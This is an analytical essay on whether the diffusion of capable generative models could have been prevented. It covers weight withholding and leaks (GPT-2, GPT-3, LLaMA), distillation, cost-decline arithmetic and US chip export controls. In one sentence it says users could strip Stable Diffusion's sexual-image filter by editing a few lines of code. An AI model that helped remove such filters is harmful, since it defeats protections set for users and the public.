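# Could the spread of capable generative models have been prevented?

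## What preventing the spread would have meant

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images or software code on request. To train one, a developer runs a program that works through an enormous collection of examples and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good enough. Anyone who has the file of weights can run and alter the model. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so only a few companies can be first to develop a new capability. The capability usually reaches other developers and users later, through a process called diffusion.

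Since 2019, many people have tried to stop or slow the spread of capable generative models. Developers have withheld model weights or given access only to chosen customers. The US government has restricted exports of advanced chips, and Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT. Scientists and campaigners have called for pauses and boycotts, and legislators have banned particular uses. Whether any of this could have worked depends on what "prevent" means.

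### Never, later, or to fewer people

Preventing the spread of a capability could mean any of three things: ensuring that it never exists, delaying it, or limiting how many people can use it. A treaty that stops anyone from training a certain kind of model is meant to do the first. A chip ban that leaves a rival two years behind is meant to do the second, and a company that keeps a model on its own servers and turns most applicants away is doing the third. People who say that the technology "can't be stopped" generally mean that the first is impossible. They may be right, but it doesn't follow that the technology can't be delayed or access to it limited.

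Preventing the spread forever would have been very demanding, because almost all the opportunity to do so comes before a model is trained. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments might lose the power to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a state might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore proposes that governments prohibit training above a threshold of compute (the computing work that goes into a model), track the chips, and restrict research that makes training cheaper. His concern is models capable of catastrophe rather than chatbots in general, but any large model takes far more chips to train than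 to run.

Delay is a more modest goal, but it can still help a lot. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) draw attention to the period between a leading developer discovering a dangerous capability and malicious actors gaining it. Defenders can use that time to repair software, and governments can use it to put controls on laboratory equipment or orders of synthetic DNA. The value of a year's delay varies by field. A strong model can find software vulnerabilities before a weaker model exploits them, but even a very capable protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped design.

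Restricting access would have shut out most of the people who would have done something useful with the models. Pilz and colleagues expect the range of applications to widen once research collectives and individuals can build advanced models, because their interests are broader than those of companies. They also grant that published weights let independent researchers scrutinise a model, but they advise developers of advanced models to share weights only with responsible researchers, because publication cannot be undone.

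### Five ways out of the bakery

Suppose a bakery is known for a loaf that no other shop can make. The loaf, or the ability to make it, can leave the bakery by five routes, and each has a counterpart for generative models.

Developers can spread the ability to build a model by publishing how they made it, and for years they routinely did. In 2019 OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms of its language model GPT-2. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it gave almost no such information. By then, Pilz and colleagues observe, advances in these areas spread mainly through employees who changed companies.

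A rival developer may try out a model, or merely hear about it, and experiment until it has trained a new model that matches the first. This is called replication, and it doesn't require the original model's weights. Knowing that the result is possible is already a good part of the help a rival needs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives two cases. A small team of academics came close to reproducing the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, working from limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several developers followed within months.

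Anyone who gets a model's weights, whether by gift or by theft, can keep and use them indefinitely, and the developer cannot take them back. Meta gave away the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, making it an open-weight model, one that anyone may download. A foreign state or a competitor might steal the weights of a model whose developer meant to keep them private.

A developer with a weaker model can improve it by training it on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Ho guesses that this cuts the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, and by much more if the developer wants only one narrow skill. Distillation also needs surprisingly little data. About four billion tokens (fragments of words) can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and Ho reckons that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's model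 Claude. Smaller copies perform worse. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, while a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 per cent.

Most customers only want a model's outputs, which they buy through hosted access. The model runs on its provider's servers, and people reach it through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other programs). The provider can charge, set conditions and refuse service, but the capability still reaches customers, and at a lower price each year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* records a more than tenfold fall in the price per token at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. A company that sells hosted access widely also supplies the material for distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs to copy the original's abilities.

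### Why a capability spreads even when nobody shares it

A developer can decline to publish, guard its weights and choose its customers. Replication is harder to shut off, because it gets cheaper whatever the first developer does. Pilz and colleagues describe the process with two functions. A developer spends a sum of money i. The function f_h turns the money into compute, counted in operations, and f_a turns the compute into performance p, a measurable score such as a model's error in predicting text:

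p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, f_h because chips deliver more operations per dollar and f_a because researchers find better algorithms. Combined, they give compute efficiency, the performance achieved for a given amount of spending on training.

Rising efficiency makes a fixed level of performance cheaper, so more people can afford it (the access effect). Training a program to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Rising efficiency also means that a fixed budget buys a better model than it did the year before (the performance effect).

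Together, the two effects allow leaders to stay ahead while capabilities spread. If a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual each have a fixed budget, the large company is the first to reach some capability X as efficiency rises. Later the medium-sized company can afford X, and eventually so can the individual, but by then the same efficiency gains have taken the large company well beyond it. In practice the lead can grow, because big developers keep raising their spending, make discoveries they do not publish, and in some cases design their own chips.

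A richer developer's lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so there is almost nothing to gain from spending more to improve them. Likewise, if a mediocre model is good enough for some misuse, a much better one elsewhere protects nobody unless someone uses it for defence.

Data on language models fit the general picture. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, differences in training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance, and the top model at the end of the period used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start. Far below the frontier, the compute major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score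 fell 50-fold. About half of that reduction came from techniques that particular companies kept secret, which suggests that secrecy slows the access effect somewhat.

### How much delay a barrier buys

Some arithmetic gives a sense of scale. Let algorithms improve 3-fold a year, so that equal performance needs a third of the compute, and let the price-performance of chips double every two years, which is 1.41-fold a year. The cost of a fixed capability then falls 3 × 1.41, or about 4.2-fold, each year. Over three years that compounds to about 76-fold, and a capability that cost $100 million costs about $1.3 million. (The ImageNet figures work out at about 3.8-fold a year, which is reassuringly near.)

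Now suppose that a measure multiplies some actor's costs by k, for instance because a chip ban leaves it with worse chips or a smuggler's prices. Call the capability's cost today C, the actor's budget B, and the yearly fall in cost g. Without the measure the actor waits until C / g^t has come down to B, which takes ln(C/B) / ln g years. With the measure the cost starts at kC and the wait is ln(kC/B) / ln g. Subtracting one from the other leaves

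delay = ln k / ln g

The delay doesn't depend on the budget or the original cost, so it is the same for a poor actor as for a rich one, provided that neither could afford the capability on the first day. For k = 10 and g = 4.2, it is about 1.6 years. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year rather than 3-fold, g is about 8.5 and the delay is about 1.1 years. The delay grows with the logarithm of k, so it is finite for any finite k, and raising costs a hundredfold instead of tenfold only doubles it, to 3.2 years when g = 4.2.

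A measure that slowed g would do far more. If research on algorithms stopped and only chips kept improving, the cost would take twelve and a half years to fall from $100 million to $1.3 million, instead of three (again by simple calculation). This is why Barnett wants to restrict research. Doing so would also make his scheme intrusive, because officials might have to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

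The formula uses a fixed budget and a constant g that is the same for everyone, assumptions that Pilz and colleagues also make at first and then relax. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in computing hardware investment at roughly 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, and an actor whose budget grew at that pace would wait just under one year instead of 1.6. The formula also applies only if nobody leaks or releases the weights. Once somebody does, the remaining delay is the time a download takes. Distillation also shortens the delay.

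Real lags suggest that these assumptions often fail. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A tenfold cost disadvantage would produce a lag that short only if costs fell a thousandfold a year, which hardly anyone believes. Yet roughly tenfold gaps do occur. Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at a tenth of a speculative figure for o1. Borrowed ideas, distillation and growing budgets probably explain the short lag better. The formula is therefore best read as the delay a cost barrier would cause if falling costs were the only way to catch up.

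### How fast costs really fall

The hardware part of g is fairly well established, but the algorithmic part is much less certain. For hardware, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3-fold a year and *From AGI to ASI* uses 1.5. A doubling every two years, or about 1.4-fold a year, falls between them.

The familiar estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 3-fold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.2-fold a year by a different method. It takes the fall in the price of running open-weight models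 at a fixed test score and removes the part due to cheaper hardware.

Other recent estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on one scale of ability and estimated 6-fold progress. Their estimate depends on how much ability extra compute adds when the algorithms stay the same, which they could measure only from three families of Meta's Llama models. Two of the families implied 4-fold and 5-fold progress and the third implied 20-fold, for reasons they could not identify. In February 2026, Anson Ho gave a personal best guess of 10-fold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which included the later stages of training that earlier estimates mostly miss. The highest estimate, 60-fold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research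 Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute and averages the trends using subjective weights.

The last column below is arithmetic: the delay from a tenfold rise in costs, with chips improving 1.41-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for equal performance | Range given | Delay for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
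| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | 1.7 years (1.1 to 2.4) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.5 years (1.0 to 3.0) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 1.1 years (0.5 to 6.6) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 0.9 years (0.5 to 2.2) |
| MIRI | about 60-fold | none | 0.5 years |

Ho explains that the ranges are wide because developers often do not disclose training compute, and because tests become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend on them. Trend lines fitted to a handful of models have produced implausible rates, as high as 30,000-fold a year. He also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the earlier method wrongly treats all laboratories as equally skilled, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. MIRI's choice to follow the model trained with the least compute at each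 capability level has some merit for the question of spread, because followers also try to reach known capabilities with as little compute as possible. But their methods can include distillation, so MIRI's figure probably combines routes that the formula treats separately, and it belongs at the edge of the range.

More fundamentally, there may be no single g. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with individual innovations removed to measure the compute each one saved. Earlier work had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold at small scale. Most of the rest appeared to come from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the training run.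 If that is right, small actors have gained much less from better algorithms than large ones. A 100-fold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year, and a tenfold barrier would then last about three years for an actor confined to small runs (arithmetic).

Ho points out two limits of that result. The experiments stop at 10^18 operations, though the conclusions extend to 10^23, and they leave out gains from better data, which he thinks account for much of the progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the bias toward large runs as established, but adds that people under a lasting shortage of compute might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A chip restriction could therefore speed up the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. For a tenfold barrier with the other routes closed,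 estimates of the delay from half a year to about three years are defensible.

### Four questions for each attempt

To assess a measure, we need to know what it reached, how long it held, which of the five routes people used to get past it, how much money and enforcement it took, and which good uses people had to give up. An export control on chips, for example, makes training more expensive for the buyers it covers but does nothing about a file that is already on the internet. Substitution also counts as getting past a measure, as when users or developers who lose one supplier turn to another.

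A delay before a capable model becomes public does not by itself show that a measure made a difference. Suppose a developer withholds its model's weights and a rival publishes an equally good model nine months later. If the developer would otherwise have released its weights at once, and the rival would have published on the same day anyway, withholding them delayed public access to a model of that quality by nine months. If the developer had never intended to release the weights, the policy had no effect. Estimating what would have happened without a measure requires a comparison with similar models whose developers withheld nothing, a country without such a measure, or the trend before it began.

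Such comparisons rarely isolate a single cause. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months, and since January 2026 it has measured a lag of four months. Chip controls could account for the extra month, but so could decisions by a few companies to stop publishing weights, or chance differences in when models were released. Nobody can tell which from the lag alone.

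## Withheld and leaked weights, from GPT-2 to LLaMA

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish its weights. AI researchers normally shared their trained models very freely, as Howard (2019) noted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, and OpenAI had itself published GPT-2's predecessor. It is therefore fairly clear that the weights would otherwise have gone online at once.

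Over the next four years, developers also restricted access to the weights of GPT-3, image generators and Meta's LLaMA, with varying strictness. Each time, someone made comparable weights publicly available within a period ranging from a week to almost three years.

### GPT-2 in four instalments

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could continue for a page or more. On familiar topics about half of its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model's weights, the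 training code and the dataset.

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to keep their number small at first while the field discussed what to do. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

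The schedule took shape only in May, when OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It had released a version with 124 million weights, or parameters, in February, and it followed with versions of 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The technology news site Synced (2019) reported the release of the full 1.5-billion-parameter version on 5 November. Between these releases, OpenAI gave selected institutions early access to the larger versions so that they could look for problems.

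Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and used it to generate propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. Yet when OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and cited the small increase in credibility from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason for the release.

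That report is decent evidence that GPT-2 itself did little harm. The public had been able to download the 774-million-parameter version since August, and readers found its text nearly as convincing as the full model's, so large-scale use of it to produce fake text should have left some trace by November. The report is weaker evidence about quiet misuse, because someone who runs a model on a private machine leaves no record with the developer, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. The delay probably prevented little harm, although nobody could have been sure of that in February.

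The delay was also shorter than the nine months between OpenAI's first and last releases. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, covers two replications by students. Connor Leahy, in Munich, announced that he would publish his copy and then changed his mind. In late August, two graduate students at Brown University published a full-size copy, which they estimated had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI kept to its timetable for another eleven weeks, explaining that it wanted to give the field a complete test case.

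Withholding therefore delayed public access by about six months, partly because other groups also held back. Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts models, decided not to release its large GPT-2 model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of their text generator, GROVER, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its model. If every capable group had published as soon as it could, one of them might have done so before the Brown students.

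Many researchers thought withholding the model for even six months was unjustified. Howard said that academics who work on language reacted largely negatively, with some saying that the model was nothing special and others that OpenAI wanted media attention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, left open whether withholding was right but objected to hints of danger without evidence. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* took OpenAI's side, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers should weigh misuse before they publish.

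MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating. But in such partnerships, outside testers who depend on the developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access, which would make it harder for the developer to punish critics.

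### GPT-3 and the two-year gap

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3, described in a May 2020 paper, more tightly than it had to GPT-2. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and this time OpenAI offered no smaller version to download. Customers used it through a commercial API, and, as VentureBeat reported, OpenAI licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft.

The best account of what followed is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier. He examined nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", which he defined as trained to predict text, using all their weights in each prediction, and taking at least 10^23 operations to train. For each he collected the date, compute, cost and team size from published papers and correspondence with people who had worked on such models. Most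 of the numbers are estimates, so he gave 90 per cent confidence intervals, which are ranges he thought 90 per cent likely to contain the true value.

Cottier also sorted the models by how developers had made them. He counted a model as a replication only if it had the same architecture as the original and scored within 2 per cent of it on the same tests. Most developers preferred incremental research, changing the method somewhat to try to improve on the original. That makes sense, since a bigger or better model brings more credit than a copy. Their work still spread the capability to another developer, even when that developer shared nothing.

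DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, was the first to surpass GPT-3. Its model Gopher finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but DeepMind waited another year before describing it publicly and did not release the weights. Outsiders had no comparable model until May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, when Meta produced OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could get them. BLOOM, from the international collaboration BigScience, followed that summer, and anyone could download it.

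Even 23 months is probably too short. OPT-175B scored about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, just inside Cottier's limit, but readers of his study objected that OPT was much worse in practice. He later conceded that if he were starting again, he would probably not count it as a successful replication. As of November 2022, he was 90 per cent confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3. By that stricter standard, the gap had already reached two and a half years.

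Matching or nearly matching GPT-3 had meanwhile become much cheaper. The table gives Cottier's estimates, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
| Compute cost including trials and failures | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
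| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The cost of the final training run fell about sevenfold in two years, slower than the 4.2-fold a year used earlier. But Meta had copied GPT-3's design, so it gained little from better algorithms. Most of the saving came from a newer generation of Nvidia chips, up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI had used, and Meta's engineers also kept their chips busier. In March 2022 DeepMind published a more efficient training method, which uses a smaller model and more text. Cottier estimated that this would have cut the cost of matching GPT-3 threefold. Together, the two savings would have cut the cost about 21-fold in 23 months, or nearly fivefold a year.

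### What held the followers back

Compute was the largest obstacle Cottier found. For a typical project, it cost about 16 times as much as the developers' salaries, though his range was 3 to 81 times. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost much less, perhaps $660,000. The second largest obstacle was expertise, because few people had spread one training run over many chips and worked out what went wrong when it failed.

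Money could make up for some missing skill. Cottier estimated that with a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3, because that budget left almost no room for mistakes. With $10 million, about four people with two years' experience of training large models might have managed it. As far as he could tell, every GPT-3-like model publicly known by the spring of 2022 came from a company with over $10 million in capital and a serious interest in machine learning, or from a partnership that included one.

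Among groups without money, EleutherAI tried hardest to replicate GPT-3. Leahy co-founded this research collective the year after he decided not to release his copy of GPT-2. According to *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's own history, it began in July 2020 with the goal of a public replication. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its new hardware, lent the group chips for free. GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters. It used less than a third of GPT-3's training compute and performed significantly worse than GPT-3.

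Cottier blamed the shortfall on a lack of chips, but EleutherAI may have been able to go further and partly chosen not to. If so, some of the two-year gap was voluntary, which makes the gap weaker evidence of how well a compute barrier holds. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX, thought there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had the skills for a full replication and lacked only the compute. Cottier suspected that this was too confident, since the team had never faced the problems that appear at full scale. Restraint and a shortage of chips may both have contributed, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell how much each did.

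Cost can't explain Meta's timing either. A company of its size could have paid $49 million in 2020, let alone $6 million in 2022. So could Google, which by Cottier's estimate took 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with its model PaLM. He concluded that Google and DeepMind had mainly lacked conviction, because they did not yet realise how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size.

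Running a model was far cheaper than making one. Cottier calculated that someone with BLOOM's weights could generate 150 million English words in a day for $240 in computing costs, against $4,000 through OpenAI's API. Running BLOOM independently required a very good computer science graduate and about three months of preparation. By withholding GPT-3's weights, OpenAI prevented people with these resources from running such a model themselves for roughly two years. It also kept researchers from examining the model's internals and adapting it freely, and French research agencies contributed €3 million worth of computing so that BigScience could train a model that allowed both.

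### A waiting list for pictures

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a hosted model that makes images from written descriptions, and put would-be users on a waiting list. Stability AI, a London start-up, was working on a similar model, Stable Diffusion. The company also began with hosted access but planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a review of release methods, reports that somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version opened. Stability AI officially published them on 22 August.

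The waiting list had thus kept this kind of image-making scarce for about four and a half months. OpenAI dropped the list at the end of September and credited improved safety filters. That may well be true, but by then anyone still waiting could run Stable Diffusion on a home computer with a decent graphics card. The leak can't have mattered much, since the owner was about to give the file away.

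Image models spread in months rather than the years GPT-3 took, largely because they were much cheaper to train. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, and a rough calculation supports that order of magnitude. Epoch AI's database lists about 5 × 10^22 training operations for the model, a sixth of GPT-3's total, and Stability AI used the newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient. Together, these differences would reduce GPT-3's $12 million cost by a factor of up to 36, to as little as about $330,000. A young company could raise that much without help from Microsoft or the French state.

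Stable Diffusion came with a filter against sexual images, but users could remove it by editing a few lines of code. DALL-E 2's users could not remove its filter, because it ran on OpenAI's servers. Because Stable Diffusion's code and weights were public, artists could also train the model on their own styles, and programmers could build tools around it for free. A longer waiting list at OpenAI would not have prevented any of this, because Stability AI did not need OpenAI's permission or weights.

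### LLaMA gets out

Meta tried a middle course in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers case by case, under a licence that forbade commercial use. By Meta's account, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, though GPT-3 was more than ten times its size.

Within about a week, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to remove some of the copies, with little effect. Thirty-three months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, anyone could download a model that was arguably better than the original version.

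A leak of this kind is hard to avoid once many people hold the file. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 researchers, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights in the first month. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With 100 researchers it is still nearly 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the risk does grow with each copy, even if most holders are honest.

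Whether weights leak also depends on how much people want them. Meta had earlier shared OPT-175B in much the same way as LLaMA, and by the end of 2022 Cottier knew of no leak of any GPT-3-like model. OPT-175B was mediocre and far too large for a home computer, whereas LLaMA was good and its smallest version could run on one. Developers who gave selected users early access to their strongest models in 2026 kept the weights on their own servers, so those users had no copy to leak.

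A Stanford group soon showed how little it cost to turn such a file into something like a commercial product. The original LLaMA continued text but did not reliably follow instructions. In March 2023 the group used one of OpenAI's hosted models to generate 52,000 example instructions with responses, then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a small blind comparison, judges preferred the answers of the new model, Alpaca, about as often as those of the OpenAI model that had generated the examples. The test was preliminary, and Alpaca also stated falsehoods fluently.

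The Stanford group got LLaMA through Meta's approval process, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak. But the group published its data and method, so people with leaked weights could repeat the work, even after the group took down its public demonstration about a week later because of the cost and the model's errors. Meta had vetted applicants for its weights and OpenAI had sold only its models' outputs, but a university team combined the two for under $600.

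Meta released the weights of Llama 2 for free that July. If it would have done so without the leak, the leak brought public access to this class of model forward by less than five months. But the leak may have helped persuade Meta to release them, since vetting applicants had achieved so little. In that case, public access would have come later without the leak, perhaps from another developer.

### Would saying nothing have worked better?

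OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published a paper describing what the model could do. Some researchers came to think that the paper had been the risky part. It showed that training a familiar design with far more compute would produce impressive new abilities, and anyone with enough money could act on that.

Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier work on how performance grows with scale, another developer would have arrived at the model or the underlying insight about six months later, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He also guessed that learning of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models by six months, with the same range.

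These numbers are uncertain, partly because they depend on when experts would have expected a model of GPT-3's size, given how training compute had been growing. One way of extending the trend gave July 2020, two months after GPT-3 appeared, and another gave June 2022. DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before GPT-3, and Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher there, said only that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found it impressive as engineering but not surprising. Still, the effect was probably well above zero. Nobody else announced a comparable model for a year after the GPT-3 paper, although a year was more than enough time to build one. This suggests that most of the projects to build such models started because of GPT-3.

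OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper to be dull and skipped its usual blog post, and for six weeks hardly anyone searched for the model's name. Then, in mid-July 2020, early users of the API began to post examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and within a fortnight searches rose from 1 or 2 per cent of their peak to their peak. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in speeding up the development of later models, ahead of donated compute and free training software. The API kept the weights private, but it also let OpenAI's customers show publicly what the model could do.

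Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He believed that each delay probably slowed other developers significantly, but he did not estimate by how much. The case is stronger for GPT-3, because that paper was already public while DeepMind was withholding Gopher. In 2021 Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel and Inspur in China all announced models of similar size to GPT-3. Withholding Gopher deprived them of useful details about training, but they already knew that such models were worth building.

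Withholding tools had a similar weakness. OpenAI never released the software it had used to train GPT-3. But Nvidia, which sells the chips used for training, published its own training software, Megatron-LM, and in 2021 explained how to use it to spread a training run over thousands of chips. Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on it. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade. Other people publish software, datasets, smaller models and details of method, each for their own reasons, until an outsider has most of what is needed to rebuild a closed model. To stop it, many organisations would all have had to withhold their work, including some that profit when more people train models.

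Under full secrecy, OpenAI would also have had no API customers, and outside researchers and governments would not have known what such models could do. A senior member of OpenAI remembered even the few months before the GPT-3 paper as nerve-racking, because another group might have published first. A developer might tolerate that for half a year, which would have delayed the leading rivals' start by perhaps as long. Some smaller groups might have been delayed longer. EleutherAI, for example, formed to replicate GPT-3, which it would not have known about in July 2020.

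## American export controls on AI chips

Cottier found that compute was the largest obstacle to copying GPT-3. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to make compute harder for China to get by requiring a government licence to export advanced AI chips there. Such controls make chips scarcer and more expensive for some buyers without forbidding anyone to train a model. Those buyers should then train weaker models, or equally good ones later.

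### Why chips

Chips are an attractive target for export controls because few companies can produce them. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, and a leading developer needs tens of thousands of them. A data centre is therefore harder to move unnoticed than an algorithm, which a researcher can remember and take to a new employer.

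Yet chips are hard to keep from a determined buyer. A customer can use the same chip to train a language model, forecast the weather or recommend videos, so the seller often can't tell from an order what the customer intends. Chips last for years, and buyers can keep using those they bought before a ban. A developer can also rent time on chips over the internet from a data centre in another country.

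### The rules and their gaps

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly rewritten the rules. Each version left Chinese companies some way to get computing power without breaking American law.

| Date | What changed | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips both fast and well connected | Fast chips with slower connections (A800, H800) |
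| October 2023 | Licences for fast chips, however connected | A slower chip (H20), and rented time abroad |
| January 2025 | Caps on chips for most countries, never enforced | No change in practice |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Rented time abroad |
| July 2025 | A promise to grant H20 licences | H20s, which Beijing told companies not to buy |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the better H200 | H200s with a 25 per cent duty, and rented time |
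| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale rental abroad | Small-scale rental |

The October 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of speed (trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly. A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange condition, and Nvidia designed the slower H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban. Together they had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, the standard unit in such comparisons.

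The most ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, covered most of the world. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, just before leaving office. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country, from Poland to Yemen, had a cap of 49,901 H100-equivalents until the end of 2027, with small orders exempt and larger allowances for companies that met strict security rules. The cap measured computing power, so a country that waited for Nvidia's more powerful GB300 could buy only about 13,000 of those chips.

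The same rule put model weights under American export control for the first time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that the rule created a category for closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not export such weights to the bottom tier, and elsewhere only companies from the top tier could store them, in heavily secured data centres, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Open-weight models were exempt. CSIS noted that this gave developers in middle-tier countries an incentive to publish their models, because doing so would free them from the weight controls.

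The diffusion rule never restrained anyone. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that most of the rule, including the control on model weights, was formally repealed in November 2026.

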